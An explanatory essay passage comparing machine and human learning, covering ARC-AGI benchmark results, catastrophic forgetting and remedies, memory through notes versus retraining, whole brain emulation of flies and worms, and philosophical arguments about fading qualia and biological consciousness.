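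In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) accepts that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, and that nobody has found their learning algorithms in a brain. He still regards these systems as a natural provisional model of human learning, because they learn to do recognisably similar things and nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn to do them.

Richard Sutton disagrees. In supervised learning, a system compares its answers with correct ones, and Sutton says this "is not something that happens in nature", because squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild replies that the correct answers need not come from a teacher. When a model guesses the next word of a sentence, the guess can be checked against the actual word, and brains may check their own guesses in similar ways. If Rothschild is right, models and people may differ mainly in their starting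 points and in how much practice they need. On Sutton's view, a better way of learning from text would leave the more important difference in place.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

If pretraining stands in for evolution, it makes sense to ask how quickly a pretrained model can learn something new. The researcher François Chollet started the ARC-AGI tests, which are meant to measure this. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

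In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. These are some of the results on ARC Prize's leaderboard in late November 2026.

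| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

A typical person would score below the 100% that these comparisons often list for humans. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on one set of puzzles from the first version. About nine or ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and the designers required only that two of them solve it within two attempts. For ARC-AGI-3, about 500 members of the public played the games. The standard for each level was at first the second-best player and is now the median player. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this change was meant to reduce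 the effect of luck. The median still leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level.

The models therefore do better than most people, without trying everything. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed on average 52% fewer actions per level than the human standard. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient for longer. It warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

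This quick learning depends on the slow learning before it. The BabyLM organisers found that their small models had seen too little text to learn reliably from examples in the prompt. They cite research in which the internal mechanism for such learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The 100 million words a child hears come to roughly 130 million tokens, so the mechanism needs about 20 to 40 times as much. A fully trained model can match or beat people at learning a new game from little experience, which compensates for its poor data efficiency in training but does not remove it.

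### Why new learning erases old

A model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a game in one session but does not retain them for the next. One remedy would be to keep training it while people use it. However, a network trained only on new material tends to lose its old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with only two weights can show how this happens. Suppose a café sells a coffee and a bun together for £5, and the network has learned to price this order by adding £1 for the coffee to £4 for the bun. The café then starts selling coffee alone for £3. Training on the new orders raises the coffee weight to £3 but leaves the bun weight at £4, because the new orders contain no buns. The network now charges £7 for the pair. Prices of £3 for the coffee and £2 for the bun would have been right for both orders, but the network could not have learned them from the new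 orders alone. In a large network, each weight contributes to many skills, so a change that improves one skill can damage others that the new examples don't test.

**Replay** mixes old examples with the new ones. If the network trains on both kinds of order, only £3 for the coffee and £2 for the bun give no errors, so it will settle on those prices. Dupoux and colleagues describe how the brain also replays recent experience during sleep, which seems to help memories last. But engineers have to keep the old examples and use computing power to train on them again. If the old material runs to trillions of words, they can replay only a sample, and a skill that the sample misses may still fade.

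Another method, Elastic Weight Consolidation, needs no old examples during the new training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old skills and penalises changes to the important ones. In the café, both weights matter equally to the old order. If the penalty counts as much as the error on the new order, training minimises (*c* − 3)² + (*c* − 1)² + (*b* − 4)², where *c* is the coffee price and *b* is the bun price. The first term is the error on the new order, and the other two are the penalties for moving away from the old prices. The result is £2 for the coffee and £4 for the bun, so the network gets both orders wrong by £1. This problem is smaller in large networks, because they usually have many weights that matter little to any one skill.

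Engineers can also leave the old weights unchanged and add **separate parameters** for the new task. The café network could have a third weight that adds £2 when someone orders only a coffee. It would then get both totals right, though it has to recognise when to use the extra weight. A related approach is to update **sparse parameters**, a small share of the weights that the network uses heavily for the new material and hardly uses for other material.

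The last two approaches don't change the weights. The system can store the price of a coffee, £3, in a **note** and look it up when somebody orders one. Or it can keep the new receipts in its **working text** and learn from them there, as models do in the ARC-AGI games.

| Approach | Coffee (£3) | Coffee and bun (£5) | Bun (£2) | Removal or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on new orders only | £3 | £7 | £4 | Neither |
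| Replay old orders | £3 | £5 | £2 | Removal |
| Penalise changes | £2 | £6 | £4 | Partial removal |
| Add separate weights | £3 | £5 | £4 | Partial removal |
| Notes or working text | £3 | £5 | £4, or £2 if the model works it out | Compensation |

The bun column shows whether the new fact has changed what the network knows about related things. Anyone who learns that a coffee costs £3 and that a coffee and a bun together cost £5 can work out that the bun costs £2. Replay gives the right price because it forces one set of weights to fit everything. Separate weights protect old knowledge by isolating it from the new, so they also preserve the old price of the bun. A capable model with both receipts in its prompt can do the subtraction, but it has to repeat it every time it needs the price.

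Even replay removes the difference only if it happens while the model is in use. When developers collect new data and retrain a model, they change its weights permanently, but the model did not learn from the new situation while it was handling it. Some researchers use test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights as it works on a problem. These systems commonly discard the changes afterwards, so they keep nothing they learned. Dupoux and colleagues contrast this and similar methods, which they describe as minor variations on a rigid system, with children, who learn a whole language during their lives.

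### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux and colleagues think protecting old skills is only part of the problem. Engineers now choose a model's data, decide what kind of training it gets and when, and check the results. A child does much of this herself. Given a new toy, a toddler may play with it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions, or imagine what the toy might do.

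They propose a machine with three parts. System A learns by observation. It builds a model of the world by predicting what it will see or hear, much as a language model learns by predicting text. Infants learn this way too. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. System A handles large amounts of data well but cannot choose what data to learn from next.

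System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, as a baby does when learning to walk. It can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs a great many attempts. System A could supply a simplified model of the world, so that System B can plan instead of trying actions blindly. System B could in turn collect the observations that would teach System A the most.

The controller, System M, selects the kind of learning. It monitors a few internal signals, such as surprise and uncertainty, or pain and energy level if the machine has a body. It then connects or disconnects the other systems and a memory of past episodes. If the machine's predictions keep failing, System M might make it explore. When the machine is resting, System M might disconnect the sensors and motors and replay old episodes, as the brain does in sleep.

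System M would stay fixed throughout the machine's life. Dupoux and colleagues would design it through an outer loop that imitates evolution. Each machine lives a simulated life, the designers' program scores the result, and the starting design changes accordingly. This requires a lot of computation because a whole life yields only one data point, and they expect to need millions. Even if a simulator could fit a ten-year childhood into an hour, nearly 88,000 times faster than real time, a million childhoods would take a thousand computers six weeks.

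Dupoux and colleagues have not yet built the full system, and they think machines that can learn so broadly by themselves are probably decades away. They suggest two tests for comparing such machines with people: how many tries it takes to learn a new video game, and how many hours of exposure it takes to learn a language as well as a child does. They published the paper in March 2026, and within six months GPT-6 had effectively passed a test of the first kind, ARC-AGI-3, without a System M. No machine has passed the second, as the BabyLM results show. The estimate of decades now looks less secure, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require a machine to remember anything after a game ends.

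### How far notes and retraining can go

The rival view is that a model doesn't need to change its weights in use, because a longer context, good notes and frequent retraining would let it do whatever a person does by learning on the job. Dario Amodei has said that ideas close to existing ones might be enough for lasting memory. The best evidence for this view comes from teams that raised their scores on ARC-AGI-3 by improving what the model could remember.

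OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to how GPT-5.6 Sol played the benchmark's games. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compacted its history when it became too long. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

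Zeng and colleagues went further with Schema, a system that makes a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without Schema and 95% with it. The 95% is slightly inflated because Schema replayed games with poor scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. But the model's weights did not change, so the improvement came from how the system recorded and used its experience.

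Smaller models can benefit too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays by testing guesses with short bursts of action. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can read after its working text has filled up and started again. It is not trained on the test games. Running offline on a single graphics processor for nine hours, it scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the contest's grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, rose to 91.25% from 24.03% the year before.

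The results for GPT-6 Astra are less favourable to notes. At the same maximum effort, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% when it also kept its hidden reasoning. Its notes were careful, and ARC Prize describes them as a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The hidden reasoning evidently contained useful information that the model did not write down, or could not easily recover from its notes.

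A system cannot practically keep everything for long. A working text of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, as many as the child in the earlier calculation hears in four weeks. Ten years of that speech would take more than 130 million tokens. Compaction makes room by discarding detail, so the system has to predict which details will matter later.

Retraining could take over at that point if it happened often enough. The ARC-AGI leaderboard lists new OpenAI models on 9 July, 2 September, 29 September and 17 November 2026, on average about six weeks apart. Office workers might well put up with a colleague who absorbed the lessons of the job every six weeks and relied on notes in between. But a new model made for everyone is unlikely to learn how one hospital arranges its night shifts, and the hospital may not want to share the records needed for that.

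Notes work best when the model already has the skills it needs and only the facts or rules are new, as in the ARC-AGI games. They are much less useful for a skill that comes from many small corrections. A trainee radiologist can write down every rule in the textbook and still misread scans that an experienced colleague reads at a glance. If a model gained that skill in pretraining, the notes only need to cover local procedures; otherwise its weights will have to change, either through retraining or through learning on the job.

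Developers may prefer retraining even if they learn how to do without it. They can test a model with fixed weights once, give every user the same one, and read and delete its notes. If a hospital bought a thousand copies of a model that learned on the job, it would soon have a thousand different models to check. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that the more freedom a system has to explore and learn, the harder it is to guarantee that it will keep to its intended goals.

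## Removing every difference: brain emulation and neuron replacement

Giving a machine human abilities one at a time requires engineers to work out what each ability consists of. They could avoid much of that work by copying a whole brain in enough detail to capture every relevant feature, including any that nobody has identified. This is the extreme case of premise 3, which holds that a machine with all the relevant differences removed would have a human-level mind.

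Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the goal as software so faithful to a particular brain that it behaves in essentially the same way. They distinguish emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a system's behavior as well as the behavior itself, from simulation, which reproduces only the behavior. For example, an emulator of an old games console copies how the console's processor and memory work, so it can run games that the emulator's programmer has never seen.

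*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but a diary holds far too little information to reveal the state of the brain that produced it. If someone asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would contain the memory, if there was one.

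### From a brain to a program

The usual plan has five steps:

1. **Scan.** Researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so they have to record its activity beforehand.
2. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct the mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.
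3. **Infer how each cell and connection behaves.** Researchers estimate how strong each synapse is and how easily each neuron fires, using the recordings and whatever the pictures reveal.
4. **Simulate.** A computer calculates the brain's activity from moment to moment, ideally with a simulated body and surroundings to supply its input.
5. **Check against the original.** Researchers compare the result with recordings they did not use to build it, with the animal's behaviour, and with what happens when they switch particular neurons on or off.

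Sandberg and Bostrom think brain emulation requires rather little understanding of how brains produce thought, just as a monk could copy a manuscript in a language he didn't know. But the monk would need to know which marks were letters and which were stains, and researchers need to know which features of a brain to record. They therefore still have to list the relevant differences, but the list contains cell parts and chemicals instead of mental abilities.

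### How fine a copy?

The console emulator copies the 0s and 1s in the machine's memory and ignores the exact voltages, because small changes in voltage don't turn a 0 into a 1. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent water doesn't have it, because small eddies alter large ones, so nobody can predict the flow without calculating the small eddies too. Whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has some level below which the details stop mattering.

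They list eleven levels at which a copy might work. At level 1, a program reproduces only broad functions, as in traditional AI. Level 4 represents individual neurons and their firing. Level 5 adds voltages and ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals. Below those come proteins, single molecules and, at level 11, quantum effects. Further down the list, researchers generally need less understanding but more computing power. The basic mechanics of molecules are well understood, for instance, but a brain contains an enormous number of them.

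In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that the first emulations would need some detail from level 8 or 9. Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the required level of detail as a central unresolved question.

An emulation would not have to do exactly what its original did. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error can grow until the copy and the original make different choices. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done given the brain's own noise, as a person presumably does from one day to the next.

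### What researchers have copied so far

Researchers have complete wiring maps only for small animals. The largest covers the brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) of a male fruit fly, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts the number of neurons at more than 166,000.

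| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What simulations have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | About ten complete maps | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Several whole brains scanned; corrections under way in 2025 | Control of eye position; swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in a female brain; over 166,000 in a male brain and nerve cord | Complete for both sexes | Feeding and grooming responses; steering while walking |
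| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons | Activity in parts of the cortex, with partly estimated wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly uncorrected | No human behaviour; simplified networks of nearly human size have run as hardware tests |

One of the best-tested models is of the female fly's brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons, using the same simple rule for each. A neuron's voltage drifts towards its resting value, and each incoming signal pushes it up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The size of each push is the number of synapses between the two neurons multiplied by a constant. The researchers adjusted only that constant and took the other numbers from the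 wiring map and earlier measurements.

When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron fired that helps a real fly extend its feeding tube. To test whether the wiring was responsible, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones. The motor neuron then fired in only one of 100 runs.

They also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron could trigger this movement by themselves, then used light to switch on each type in living flies. Ten of the 11 types the model had picked out produced the movement, as did four of the 95 it had ruled out. This accuracy is impressive for a model in which every neuron is identical.

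In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that employs Shiu, connected the model to a virtual body with 87 joints. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean simulated dust off its antennae, and eats. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company explains that separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The brain model sends them only a few commands, such as to turn or speed up, and the team set the strength of each command's effect by hand. The model of the fly's vision has little effect on its behaviour. The simulation largely lacks learning and hormonal changes.

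The release of the male map led to many more virtual flies, including ones that played Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and hardly used its visual input. In other demonstrations, a trained program added on top of the wiring produced most of the behavior.

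Researchers at the Janelia research campus in Virginia modelled the connection with the body more carefully. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026), by the science journalist Xu Yue, describes their model in a report from a neuroscience conference that November. They linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons that carry signals down from the brain were active in patterns like those in living flies. This is better evidence than lifelike walking because it concerns activity inside the nervous system.

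The worm has far fewer neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986, but nobody has a convincing emulation of it. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, includes 136 detailed neurons, about 45% of the worm's total, and reproduces one style of crawling. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90% of the animal's neurons. The fly model passes that test, but only by leaving out most of what happens inside a neuron. No model yet reproduces an animal's full range of behaviour.

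Scaling up would be expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that photographing a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the map by hand another $7 billion to $21 billion. That is roughly $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Better software is reducing the cost of corrections. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

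Recording living brains may prove harder than mapping dead ones. Preserved tissue keeps for years, but a living animal moves, and its neurons fire faster than most imaging methods can follow. Researchers have recorded about half of a worm's neurons at once, and about a million in a mouse, which is around 1% of its brain. To emulate a mammal's brain, they would therefore have to work out how most neurons behave from their structure alone.

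### Why a wiring map does not fix behaviour

A hungry fly and a well-fed fly could have identical wiring and still react differently to sugar. The wiring map shows which neurons can influence each other, but not how strongly they do at a given moment.

Suppose neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron B, and each one raises B's voltage by *w* when A fires. B fires if 10*w* is greater than its threshold, *t*. If *w* is 1 and *t* is 8, B fires whenever A does. If *t* is 12, A can never make B fire by itself. The wiring map is the same in both cases, because it records the number of synapses but not *w* or *t*. Mineault notes that the map also leaves out how long each signal takes and the electrical properties of each neuron.

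The fly model's failures show that it also lacks baseline activity. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time, so quietening one can also be a signal. Shiu and colleagues suspect that a type of neuron called Phantom normally triggers feeding this way. Phantom inhibits another type, Scapula, which inhibits a third type that promotes feeding. In a real fly, activating Phantom may quieten Scapula and so allow the third type to fire. In the model, Scapula was never active, so activating Phantom could not have this effect.

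The model also missed the role of a neuron type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapses. Neuropeptides matter in worms as well. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated worm neurons and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not flow as the wiring predicted, because many travelled outside the synapses. No worm simulation in the 2025 survey included neuropeptides.

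The body also matters, because a brain simulated without one would lack the local loops that connect body parts with the neurons controlling them. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* describes a map of the female fly's brain and nerve cord that also shows which body parts the neurons serve. Most of the neurons that control a body part receive their strongest input from sensors in the same part.

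Matching an animal's behaviour doesn't establish that the wiring is right either. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate between them. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs, because the trained network had compensated for the wrong animal's brain. Researchers therefore have to compare an emulation's internal activity with the original's, or they may end up with something closer to Block's lookup machine, which gives the right responses by looking them up.

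None of this makes emulation impossible, since researchers could add the missing measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting all of them from the same small animals to learn which ones matter. But emulating a fly would not show that a person can be emulated. According to Mineault, wiring varies little between flies and drives most of what the fly brain does, while in mammals learning shapes much of what the cortex does. An emulation of a particular person would have to reproduce whatever physical changes store what that person has learned.

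### Replacing neurons one at a time

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties, some philosophers would still ask whether the emulation understood or felt anything. In 1980 John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, replied with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. She goes on talking as before. If Searle was right, her words would at some point stop meaning anything to her and neither her friends nor her doctors could tell, which Pylyshyn thought was absurd.

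Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, developed a similar story into an argument about qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. It has four premises:

1. A chip could play a neuron's full role, so replacing every neuron would leave the brain's organisation and the person's behaviour unchanged.
2. If the all-chip brain had no experience, experience must either have vanished suddenly during the replacement or faded gradually.
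3. It would not vanish suddenly when a surgeon replaced one more neuron.
4. It would not fade gradually while a clear-thinking person went on believing that it was as vivid as ever.

If all four are true, the all-chip brain is conscious. In the fading case, a woman watching basketball might see the players' bright red shirts as dull pink while sincerely insisting that they looked bright red to her. She would be wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing, even though her reasoning was sound.

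The chips might still produce a different experience, perhaps blue where neurons produce red. To rule this out, Chalmers imagines surgeons installing a chip version of one region of the patient's brain beside the original, with a switch between them. Each time they flip the switch, her experience of a red shirt changes from red to blue or back again. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals either way, so she neither notices nor mentions the change. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that she could miss it, and concludes that the same organisation produces the same experience.

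Gradually replacing neurons could cause a sudden loss of consciousness, since small changes can have abrupt effects. Water can freeze when its temperature drops by a fraction of a degree, and Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that philosophers are too quick to assume that abrupt changes need abrupt causes. However, freezing changes how water behaves, while replacing a neuron with a perfect chip doesn't change how the brain's parts affect one another. The sudden change would therefore have to be in something that has no effect on those parts.

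Searle rejected the fourth premise. In a 1992 book, he imagined a patient who is going blind as doctors replace his brain with chips. The patient wants to shout that he can't see, but hears his voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers has a good answer to this version. The wish to shout is a new thought, and the patient's brain would have to do something different to produce it. By assumption, the signals in his brain are the same as before, so nothing in it corresponds to that thought.

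A subtler version is harder to answer. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) considers a case in which the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front stay exactly the same. He sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would then miss a real change in experience. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients, unlike the woman at the basketball game, aren't thinking clearly.

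That reply still relies on her reports. People who doubt that an all-chip brain is conscious already think it would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. They have much the same reason to distrust the reports of a brain that is half chips. The argument shows that they must accept very odd errors of introspection, which counts against their view without refuting it.

### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

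Several critics think the argument fails at its first premise. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that creatures made of very different materials could share psychological states. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, considers this much less likely now, because a part's function limits what it can be made of, and neuroscientists keep discovering more functions of the brain's parts.

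Neurons pass on electrical pulses, but they also release and absorb chemicals, grow and lose connections, and interact with glia, the brain's other main type of cell. A chip could easily replace a neuron that only passed on pulses, but a replacement that did all of this might have to be so much like a cell that people wouldn't call it a chip.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth describes neurons that apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. Silicon has no metabolism, so he concludes that engineers would have to invent one for it to make a perfect substitute. He thinks only another neuron, ideally the same one, could replace a neuron seamlessly.

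The substitute may not have to be perfect, though. Neighbouring neurons respond to the pulse, whatever caused it. A chip could calculate when the waste would have built up and fire at that moment, without any waste to clear. Brains also tolerate small disturbances, such as a cup of coffee or the loss of a few cells. If the chip's errors were smaller than the brain's ordinary noise, nobody could tell the resulting behaviour from what the original brain might have done. This reply is weaker where chemicals are involved, because a living neighbouring neuron needs the actual molecule, not a calculation of it.

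A complete emulation avoids that problem because the neighbouring neurons are simulated too, so a simulated neuron can release simulated chemicals to them. For behaviour, the remaining questions are how much detail the emulation needs and how much computing power that takes.

What a system is made of can still matter for consciousness. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that even if the same organisation always produces the same experience, it could be that only neurons and similar cells can have that organisation. Someone could therefore accept everything Chalmers says about fading qualia and still doubt that any silicon system will be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues likewise treat theories that require particular materials as limiting what can realise an organisation.

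Gradual neuron replacement also differs physically from emulation on an ordinary computer. Each replacement chip sits where a neuron was and physically acts on its neighbours, while in an emulation a few processors may take turns calculating what billions of neurons do. On theories that tie consciousness to the physical causal structure of the hardware, the brain made of chips might be conscious and the emulation not, even if they behaved identically.

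### Does a conscious being have to be alive?

Seth also gives a positive argument for tying consciousness to biology. He thinks that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. The brain makes similar guesses about the body, and its main job is to use them to keep heart rate, blood oxygen and so on within safe limits. Emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. The regulation extends to the metabolism of single cells, which continually rebuild themselves, and Seth doubts that anyone can separate it from living material and run it as a program. If he is right, life is probably necessary for consciousness.

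The last step is the weakest. Engineers can build a machine that predicts and regulates its own temperature and battery charge, so the argument needs a reason why regulation counts only when the material is alive. Seth observes that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive, but until the twentieth century the same was true of everything that could play chess. He admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view.

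Seth's distinction between simulating something and creating it has more force. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. In the same way, he argues, a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which supporters of emulation tend to assume. But a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers. Neither example shows whether consciousness is more like rain or more like arithmetic.

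Seth adds that if an emulation needed very fine biological detail, that would suggest that something other than computation matters. The need for such detail could instead mean only that the brain's computation has more steps than people thought.

These doubts have little bearing on performance, and they don't rule out every artificial mind. Seth worries more about lab-grown brain tissue than about language models, because the tissue is alive.

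### An end point without a route

A successful human emulation would prove that a machine can have a human-level mind, because it would perform as well as the person whose brain was the model and use matching processes to do so. Sandberg and Bostrom treat consciousness as a separate achievement and do not try to assess it. The replacement argument makes it plausible that an emulation would be conscious but does not prove it.

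A successful brain emulation would not show that engineers can reach a human-level mind by improving language models. Neuron replacement starts with a working human brain, and each step is safe because the new chip does what the old neuron did. A language model has no parts that correspond to a person's neurons, so engineers cannot replace them one by one with copies of ours. A language model with a body and a lasting memory might be very capable, but it would not be a partly finished human brain.

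The limit case also doesn't show that each step towards a brain makes a machine better. The fly model with shuffled connections had the right neurons and the right mix of strong and weak connections, but it almost never produced the feeding response. When researchers removed the synapses from BAAIWorm, it could no longer crawl forward properly. A complete scan of a brain does nothing until someone works out how its parts behave. A copy of a brain could be nearly complete and still barely work, like Grace's home-made rocket car.

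Brain emulation may be harder to fund commercially than language models were. Language models became useful long before they resembled people, so developers could sell improvements along the way, but a human brain emulation that was 90% complete might be worth very little outside a laboratory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

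## Why machines built under other pressures may stay different

An emulated brain would have human weaknesses along with human abilities. It would forget names and lose its place in long sums, which few customers would pay for. Developers usually start from a machine's purpose, so they may leave in place any difference that is harmless or useful. This is an objection to premise 4, the claim that people will remove the differences.

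The objection is more serious if it applies not only to minor abilities, like Turing's example of enjoying strawberries, but also to ones that people regard as central to intelligence, such as learning quickly or breaking a problem into parts. These central abilities may be ways of coping with human limits that machines don't have.

### Three limits on human minds

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of human intelligence arises from human limitations. People have limited time to learn, one brain each to compute with, and no way to copy its contents directly into another brain.

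Limited time explains why people learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing them all. Even a whole life spent learning provides less than a million hours of experience. Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk nonstop for more than 5,000 years to say the 400 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. He counts each token as a word, but tokens are usually shorter, so 3,800 years is probably closer.

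The length of a life also affects when it makes sense to explore. A visitor leaving town tomorrow should eat at the restaurant she already likes, but someone who has just moved there should try several, because she can return to a good one for years. Griffiths suggests that childhood is long because children have the most time left to use what they discover.

People can't get more data than a life provides, so they need a good inductive bias. Developers can often buy or generate more data, which tends to be easier and work better than designing a better bias. A developer who can get enough data may therefore have no reason to fix a model's slow learning in pretraining, even though it looks like a defect compared with a child's learning.

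Limited communication explains teaching and language. When someone dies, everything she has learned is lost unless she has passed it on. Griffiths compares the way knowledge passes between generations to a statistical method called a particle filter. For example, half of a village's 100 people might think a berry is safe and half that it is poisonous. The illnesses that year are four times as probable if the berry is poisonous. If young people choose which elders to learn from by how well each elder's belief predicted the illnesses, about 80 of the next 100 villagers will think the berry is poisonous. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, also gives 80%, although no villager has done the calculation.

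Machines could simply pool their observations. Developers can also copy one machine's weights to a thousand others, so the others don't need lessons.

### Solving a Rubik's cube in 20 moves or 50

Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to show the effect of limited computation. Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and he describes the machine's solution as a gigantic lookup table of shortest paths, with little structure. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, using a method that fits in a booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences of moves and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side first.

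Rational meta-reasoning, a theory of how to decide what to think about, explains why the longer solution can be the better choice. A reasoner should pick the computation whose expected benefit most outweighs the time and other resources it uses. For someone who makes five moves a second, a 20-move solution is six seconds faster to carry out than a 50-move one. Looking for the shorter solution is worthwhile only if the search takes less than six seconds, which is hopeless for a person but may be easy for a computer.

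Subgoals can also keep people from finding the shortest solution. Someone who has completed one side of a Rubik's Cube often has to disturb it to fix the rest, while a shortest solution may not complete any side until near the end. Griffiths gives a similar explanation for why Go experts found some moves by AI systems alien. The systems chose moves that gave them a small expected advantage many turns later, without any nearer goal that a human player would recognise.

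The lookup table exaggerates the contrast, though. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 billion billion positions, so even a table with one byte for each would need 43 billion gigabytes. The researchers who proved that 20 moves are always enough to solve it divided the positions into about two billion groups and used symmetry to avoid searching most of the groups. They had far more computing power than a human solver, but still had to break the problem into parts.

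Most practical problems are much bigger than a Rubik's cube. No computer could plan a new hospital by considering every possible sequence of events up to opening day. Griffiths is right that a machine with enough computation wouldn't need subgoals, but no machine will have enough for problems like this. Any machine that solves them will need subgoals, though they may not be the ones a person would choose.

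### When machines face the same limits

Griffiths makes an exception for machines that face the same limits as people, and expects them to be more like us. For example, scientists in fields such as cosmology have little data, so they need systems that can learn from small amounts. New users may also give up on software that takes too long to learn their preferences.

Engineers handle such cases with metalearning, which searches for a good starting point. Imagine a network with a single weight that has to learn one of two tasks. The right weight is 2 for the first task and 6 for the second, and the available data can move the weight only halfway to its target. If the weight starts at 0, it ends up at 1 or 3, which is off by 1 on the first task and 3 on the second. If it starts at 4, it is off by only 1 on either task. An outer loop finds the 4 by trying many tasks and adjusting the starting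 weight. This is worth doing only when data for each task is scarce.

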